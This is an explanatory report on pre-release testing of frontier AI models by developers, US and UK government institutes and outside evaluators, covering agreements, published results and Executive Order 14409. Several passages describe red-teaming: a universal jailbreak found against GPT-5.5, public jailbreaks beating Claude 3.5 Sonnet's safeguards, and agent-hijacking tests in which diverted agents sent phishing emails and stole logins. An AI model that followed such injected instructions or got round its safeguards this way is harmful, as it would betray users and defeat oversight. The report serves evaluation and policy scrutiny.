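# Who checks frontier AI models before release, and on what evidence: governments, outside evaluators and developers

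## Who checks a frontier AI model before release, and what does each check?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The developer, the company that trains the model, also decides whether to release it. Up to three kinds of party may test the model before release: the developer's own staff, government bodies concerned with national security, and outside evaluators, which are non-government organisations separate from the developer. This testing is called pre-release evaluation, though official documents often use the term "pre-deployment".

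In the United States, the government body that checks models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers' reports often mention two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or sabotage.

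### From training to general release

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Employees can use a checkpoint before anyone outside the company sees it, for instance to write software or help with research on the next model. The developer may then give access to selected partners, such as security firms or a few large customers, before releasing the model to the public. After release, the developer continues to change the model by connecting it to new tools or updating it.

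Outside testers mostly get access to a model late and for a short time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Several people in the field no longer think that launch is when a model can first do damage, which weakens the case for testing just before it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer might keep a dangerous system for internal use only, in which case testing the public product would reveal little about it. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "just no longer the important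 barrier for harm".

On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposed embedded evaluators, outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had already suggested the less drastic step of testing at intervals: when a model overtakes the previous best during training, after a significant change to a released system, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw capability out of it.

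### The national security question and the release question

National security evaluators test what a hostile user could do with the model. Even good evidence on that question can be nearly useless for deciding whether the developer may sell the model, with its safeguards on, to a particular set of customers, and the reverse can also be true.

A model's safeguards include its trained habit of refusing certain requests, and the filters and monitors that the developer puts around it. They can hide how much the model can do, because a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability. Charnock and colleagues make this point about tests on the commercial product. Developers therefore supply testers with a reduced-safeguard model, in which the refusals or filters are weakened or removed. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of 5 May 2026, they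 do this for CAISI "frequently".

A release decision depends on the model's risk with its safeguards back in place. OpenAI (2024) gave its rule at the time in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards) for its o1 model. The company could deploy only a model whose risk score after mitigation was "medium" or below, though it could continue developing one that scored "high".

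Suppose a model without safeguards breaks into a practice company network in eight attempts out of ten, while the version for sale refuses almost everyone who asks for such help. The first result would alarm a security official, because thieves might steal the model and a rival developer with weaker safeguards might soon match it. The developer may still have a sound case for selling the version with safeguards. Conversely, a model could be of no interest to a tester of weapons knowledge but do badly on other risks that Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should cover, such as emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

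The strength of the safeguards connects the two questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak while testing GPT-5.5. This single pattern of attack got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. For someone with such a jailbreak, the product on sale is not very different from the reduced-safeguard model. OpenAI advises evaluators to state which claim they are testing: that a model has a capability, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. This advice seems right, and following it takes evaluators very little effort.

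### Testing, verification and audit

People in the field use these words loosely. OpenAI reserves "evaluation" for a particular test and calls the broader judgment an "assessment", while Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. The activities are easier to tell apart than the words. A hypothetical developer might claim, for example, that "our model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks".

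Testing means measuring what the model does. In an invented example, a tester sends the model 400 requests, 200 blunt and 200 disguised. The model refuses 196 of the blunt requests and 130 of the disguised ones. The tester now knows how one version of the model behaved on those 400 requests. A cleverer attacker may well get the model to comply more often.

Verification is an independent check of whether the developer's claim is true. For example, a developer might report that its model refused 98% of harmful requests in its own test. The verifier asks for the requests, the answers and the marking rules, confirms that the tested model is the version being released, and re-marks a sample of the answers. The 98% figure may be correct, but if the test included no disguised requests, it doesn't show whether the model would refuse a competent attacker. Verification does have one advantage over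 public testing. As Apollo Research describes, a third party can review sensitive internal material and report only the conclusion, which gives the developer credibility without revealing its secrets.

An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. Our auditor would ask which policy requires the developer to make the model refuse, who may switch the filter off for a favoured customer, whether anyone has done so, and whether a new version of the model triggers a new test. She would read records, interview staff, and probably order a test and a verification. She would then sign an opinion and state how much of it rests on information she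 had to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which they think nobody can yet do. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. Most of what the news calls independent checks on AI models is testing rather than auditing.

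### Who does what

The table compares the checkers. Its entries for outside evaluators rest largely on Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice in December 2025. Those for CAISI rest largely on NIST's announcement of May 2026 and a Tom's Hardware article from the same day, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House has since completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, under Executive Order 14409, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

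"Black-box" access in the table means the evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot look at its internal workings.

| Checker | What it tests | What access it has | Who pays | Can it stop a release? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, fitness for sale | The model at every checkpoint, training records, its own staff | The developer | Yes | A system card |
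| US government | CAISI: cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Executive Order 14409: hacking capability | CAISI: models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; its agreements allow classified testing | US taxpayers | No; developers take part voluntarily | Selected CAISI results. The framework under the order was unpublished on 10 September 2026 |
| UK AISI | Potentially harmful capabilities, such as cyber and biological ones, and safeguards | Models before release, sometimes for less than a week | UK taxpayers | No; developers take part voluntarily | Selected results; it withheld its biology findings in both joint tests of 2024 |
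| Outside evaluators | Usually a few risks each, such as deception (Apollo Research) or long unaided tasks (METR) | Mostly the same as an ordinary user or black-box; a few see reasoning traces or internal documents | Varies; sometimes the developer | No | Their own reports or passages in a system card; contracts are usually confidential |

Only the developer can stop a release, and it is the one that loses money by stopping. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. The other checkers have to persuade the developer to act, and they sometimes succeed. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

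Developers do not want outsiders to take over checking their models. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments can complement internal processes but do not replace them, as one would expect from an industry body. It also concedes that outsiders may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where the developer may lack the data or the expertise. This is hard to dispute, because a company cannot write a good test of weapons knowledge that its staff have no clearance to see.

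Governments struggle to keep enough experts to keep up with the technology. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations and have governments set the rules and supervise the auditors. Their argument is reasonable, but some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, the kind of organisations that would get the auditing work.

### How the arrangement began

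The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that made a set of promises there in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have internal and external testers play the attacker ("red-teaming") in areas including misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats.

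The promise, as reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time (GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others). A company behind its rivals could therefore have released its best model yet untested without breaking the promise. A second round that September closed this gap. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each company compared a new model with its own most advanced one. In both rounds, the companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

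Governments then built bodies that could do some of the external testing. On 2 November 2023, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's job was to test new frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The same day, at the end of an AI safety summit, governments and companies agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens (UK government, 2023). By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers, according to its own *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (UK AISI, 2024). The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, within NIST. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

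US AISI and UK AISI first tested a model together when they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. US AISI gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13 (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). UK AISI used a different set of 47 challenges, most of them private. The new model did better on the "apprentice" level tasks in that set, solving 36% against 29%.

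In biology, the American testers found that the model performed about as well as comparable models on multiple-choice questions and mostly well below human experts. With bioinformatics tools, it improved and sometimes beat the experts' scores. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the American testers' attempts, and the British testers also got past them routinely. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found other AI systems similarly vulnerable.

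Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The public got them on 19 November, four weeks after the launch. Weak safeguards may be a tolerable risk on a model that performs much like those already on sale, but it was up to Anthropic to decide whether they were. The institutes cautioned that their safeguard results were not enough on their own to determine the model's risks.

The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers three of the first test's four areas, leaving out safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and staff of the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. On the 40 American challenges, o1 solved 45%, including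 three in cryptography that no other model had solved. On the British apprentice-level tasks it scored 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model, so either result alone would have been misleading about how o1 compared with its rivals.

The copy of o1 that the testers received also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They built workarounds, warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and made no claims about any other version. They described their findings in both exercises as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They set no pass mark in either exercise, and instead compared each new model with models already on the market. They reported that o1 performed largely on a par with those models, except in cryptography.

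## What does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test, and under what agreements?

CAISI tests models mainly for how much they could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with the developers. By May 2026, five had signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

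### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the centre, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute used this access within two months, when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with UK AISI.

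Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The duties listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* were less of a break with the past than his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" suggested. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" to national security. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last duty is in tension with the others, because it requires the centre to defend the industry whose models it tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost identical duties after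 the second renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI".

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements. NIST said the two older partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, had been renegotiated to align with the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that these two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), so at least these two are still memoranda of understanding. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing time and no date before launch by which a developer must deliver its model. The agreements may contain such terms, but if they don't, the developer decides how long testing lasts and when to deliver the model.

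### How an evaluation runs

NIST describes its tests of Chinese models in much more detail than its tests of unreleased American ones, so the testing steps have to be pieced together from several accounts.

The developer first gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with reduced safeguards. In a July 2026 evaluation, for example, CAISI and UK AISI compared American models with a Chinese one and ran the American models with "system-level safeguards" disabled. These are presumably the filters and monitors around a model. If so, some of the models' trained refusals may have remained and lowered their scores.

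CAISI may then bring in other agencies. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government. NIST says that evaluators from these agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Staff from four other agencies had already helped with the o1 tests in 2024, before the 2026 agreements. Those agreements also support testing in classified environments, where the other agencies probably matter most because CAISI's own remit is to lead the unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is separate.

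NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is the best guide to how CAISI runs its tests. V4 Pro, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public science test to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's score.

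For tasks that take many steps, CAISI gave every model the same basic software for using tools and the same limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit was one million weighted tokens for hacking tasks and 500,000 for one of the software tests. Using the same limits makes the comparison fair, but a model may score low only because it ran out of tokens, and an attacker with more money could let it continue.

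Finally, CAISI reports its findings to the developer. The best-documented case is its work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Until then, CAISI had mostly measured what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as cyber and chemical-biological risk. OpenAI described the July work as a new kind of collaboration, in which CAISI attacked the product to find security holes. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI's account, reported that CAISI found two novel vulnerabilities. According to a second-hand summary of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's trial attack got past the protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

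This is good evidence that government testers can find faults that a developer's own staff have missed. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that is expensive to act on. OpenAI had strong reason to fix a vulnerability that would let a stranger hijack its customers' sessions, and the fix took a day. Acting on a finding that a model is too capable to sell would cost a developer far more.

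### The published evaluations

CAISI's longer public reports since its renaming have been about Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

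The gap was wider on security. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

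The 8% figure offers little reassurance, because it is the success rate of one common technique, and expert testers have done much better against American models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5. Lutnick welcomed the report as proof that "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm doesn't make the numbers wrong, but he oversees the centre and plainly cared which country's models did better.

The V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026 is more useful because it shows what an independent test can add to a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and fixed the set before seeing the results. The table shows seven of the nine, along with the overall score.

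| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
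| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | All five fields | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

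V4 Pro trails badly on three of the benchmarks in the table, which are the hacking challenges, the private programming test and the semi-private puzzles. DeepSeek's own report included none of the three. On the other benchmarks, V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests that suited it, or the training data may have included questions from public tests. Either possibility is a reason to have an outsider run private tests. The eight-month figure also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and a set with more mathematics and less hacking would have shrunk the gap.

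In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the planned release of its weights. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

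The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier testing did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also noted that the simulated network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. Although Kimi K3 was already on the market, the way Moonshot hosted it limited the testers to a selection of their cyber tests.

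### What stays unpublished

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST has published only a small part of this work. The most recent full public reports on American models tested before release appear to be those from the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. The 2026 reports use American models as points of comparison. The V4 Pro report names them and gives their scores for general ability, but includes no test of safeguards. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

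There are legitimate reasons for some of this difference. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI can test open-weight models without their developers' cooperation. An American company that hands over an unreleased model is sharing a trade secret, and a detailed report on what the model does without safeguards could help attackers. CAISI also publishes favorable findings about Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and NIST reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Still, an American bank choosing between a Chinese model and an American one can learn more from its government about the Chinese model's weaknesses.

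Jake Taylor, who established CAISI according to his Tech Policy Press biography and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, wants much more of the testing to be public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves, and that standardised tools and public safety benchmarks are the remedy. CAISI probably needs both public and private tests. Public tests help with trust, because outsiders cannot judge a test they cannot see, but a developer can train its model on them, and V4 Pro did worst on tests that were mostly not public.

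Publication of results has since slowed further. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. On 24 November the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it. The draft explains how to test for uplift, so it doesn't add to the published results.

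### Money, staff and legal standing

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The AP also reported staff departures. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that the director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and that his predecessor, Collin Burns, had served four days. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director and still held both posts in November.

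On 12 October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Neither the CNA report nor the Associated Press report describes anyone changing a finding.

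No statute protected the centre from such changes in May 2026, when Tom's Hardware noted that it lacked permanent legal standing. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both chambers would still have to pass the bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further, proposing an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

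### The case for keeping it voluntary

CAISI needs a developer's engineers to prepare a version of the model with the safeguards off and to explain problems such as o1's repeated failure to call a tool in 2024. A law could require the developer to deliver a model, but it would have more trouble making the engineers helpful. Under a legal duty, company lawyers would have reason to read each demand narrowly and treat every finding as possible evidence against their client, and a small centre would soon run out of staff to argue with them. NIST makes a similar but milder case for voluntary agreements, saying that they support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" and leave room to respond quickly as the technology changes.

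Anthropic's conduct gives the argument some support, because the company was still willing to let CAISI test its models while at odds with another part of the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still open in May, Tom's Hardware reported, but Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI.

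It is unclear how voluntary this cooperation was. The May agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Companies that expect mandatory testing have good reason to volunteer first, and they might give less access once the threat has gone. The United States has never required testing of frontier models, so nobody can compare voluntary and mandatory testing there. The visible result of the voluntary system is a quick fix that OpenAI wanted to make anyway. No developer is publicly known to have given up a launch because CAISI advised against it.

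## How does the classified test under Executive Order 14409 work, and who can check it?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government a way to test unreleased models outside CAISI's agreements. The order followed Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The test covers only hacking, and developers take part voluntarily. An intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), controls it. The order gives nobody outside the executive branch a right to see the test, the threshold or the results, so hardly anyone could notice if the NSA made a mistake.

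### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the scheme. It gave three departments 60 days to build a test and design a framework around it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

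The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and they share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order contains no other definition of a covered frontier model. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the test resembles CAISI's hacking challenges, whether models are tested with their safeguards on, or how many attempts they get, each of which can change a score a lot.

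The order defines the NSA director's power in one ambiguous sentence. Immediately after mentioning the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult several other officials, including the head of the cybersecurity agency, the president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director. Read literally, the sentence means that the director sets the threshold, and Tom's Hardware reads it this way in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model. The director probably does both, because the order doesn't assign anyone else to designate models.

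Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose these organisations. There is no minimum period of access, and the period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. News reports often leave out both points by shortening the rule to "30 days before release".

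The partners' early access is meant to help defenders. Section 2 of the order directs the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". If a new model can find unknown software flaws, a hospital's software supplier needs time to find and fix them before criminals get the same model.

Under the last clause of section 3, nobody may read the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but departments keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the clause more broadly, as an explicit prohibition on such requirements. The difference mattered ten days later, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law.

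A model that scores worryingly high on the benchmark becomes a covered frontier model, but the order does not specify what happens next, and nothing in section 3 prevents the developer from releasing the model.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for the review. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't want to do anything that could impede the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of an early draft that would have made the review mandatory. The order he signed was a compromise that made the review voluntary and shortened the period to 30 days.

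David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" in a post on X, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases". They could run the government's review alongside their other work before launch, he said. He added that the lawyers who draft such orders had told him the 30 days were calendar days; 30 business days would have been six weeks.

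Sacks is probably right about the delay, because a developer already spends time before launch testing and preparing the product, and the government can work in parallel. Thirty days is also generous compared with the few days outside testers usually get, provided the developer grants all of it. But the shorter period limits what officials can do if they find a problem in the fourth week.

Sacks also wrote that the framework would apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to "incremental version numbers". That claim is harder to reconcile with the order, which uses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some scale and the best existing model scores 62. A minor update that scores 63 would also be over the threshold, and so would every better model after it. To get the result Sacks describes, officials would have to keep raising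 the threshold as models improve. The order lets them do so, since they must "maintain" the benchmarking process as well as develop it, but the public cannot know whether they do.

Version numbers are a poor guide to capability. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should serve only as a first screen. Regulators would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for significant changes after the main training, incident reports, and attention to how the developer releases the model. Section 3 of the order includes only the trigger and early access.

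### An imaginary model goes through the process

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its new model, Heron, is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems. Day 0 in the table is the day Heron goes to trusted partners. The 30-day limit comes from the order, but the other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | The developer asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model | Yes. It can simply not ask, and the order gives officials no power to demand the model |
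| −50 to −35 | Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides that Heron is over the threshold | It can withhold or withdraw the model. It has no vote on the decision, and the order provides no appeal |
| −30 | The government gets access to Heron as a covered model | Yes. It can refuse, or offer ten days instead of 30 |
| −20 | The developer and officials draw up a list of trusted partners | Yes. It can reject a name, or leave the joint process and choose its own partners |
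| 0 | The partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems | Yes. It can postpone this stage or skip it |
| +40 | The developer releases Heron to the public | The decision is the developer's. The order sets no waiting period and requires no approval |

To run the benchmark, officials presumably need to use Heron before anyone knows whether it is covered. The order sets no time limit for this stage. If that time doesn't count towards the 30 days, the government may need to be involved for longer than Sacks' account suggests, and the developer has to start the process while Heron is still changing. Officials may then test a weaker version than the one that goes on sale.

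The first row matters most because the scheme relies on a developer to recognise that its model may be dangerous and to come forward. A careful company will probably do that, but a careless one might never ask, and so never find out that its model would have crossed the threshold.

### What is known of the August framework

The departments' 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said they had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies.

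White House staff went over the framework with a larger group on 4 August. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be true, since a company can agree in private, but without an announced agreement the public can't hold any of them to a commitment.

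The benchmark is classified under the order, and Axios reported that the threshold is too. The framework is unclassified, and policymakers had expected to see it, but the White House chose to withhold it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require publication.

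A few details have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions are sensible, because a thief who stole an unreleased model from the government could do the damage the order is meant to prevent. *Scoop* also reports that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. This may weaken the NSA's control in practice, though its director keeps the formal power to decide.

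The trusted partners remain unknown, as does how officials and developers choose them. It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be one. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework by 13 October. By then it had turned to a different document, the one-page accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. The companies arrange their own checks under the accord, whereas the government tests the model under the order. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord, including the end of the year for hiring external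 auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no progress on the order's framework.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch an error.

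Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and Heron solves 58 on the first run and 63 on the second. An official who controls the test and the threshold can decide whether Heron is designated by picking a run or moving the threshold, and nobody outside would know. If the official wrongly designates Heron, the developer faces a needless request for access. Wrongly clearing it is much worse, because partners or the public may get a dangerous model before the government has had its 30 days with it.

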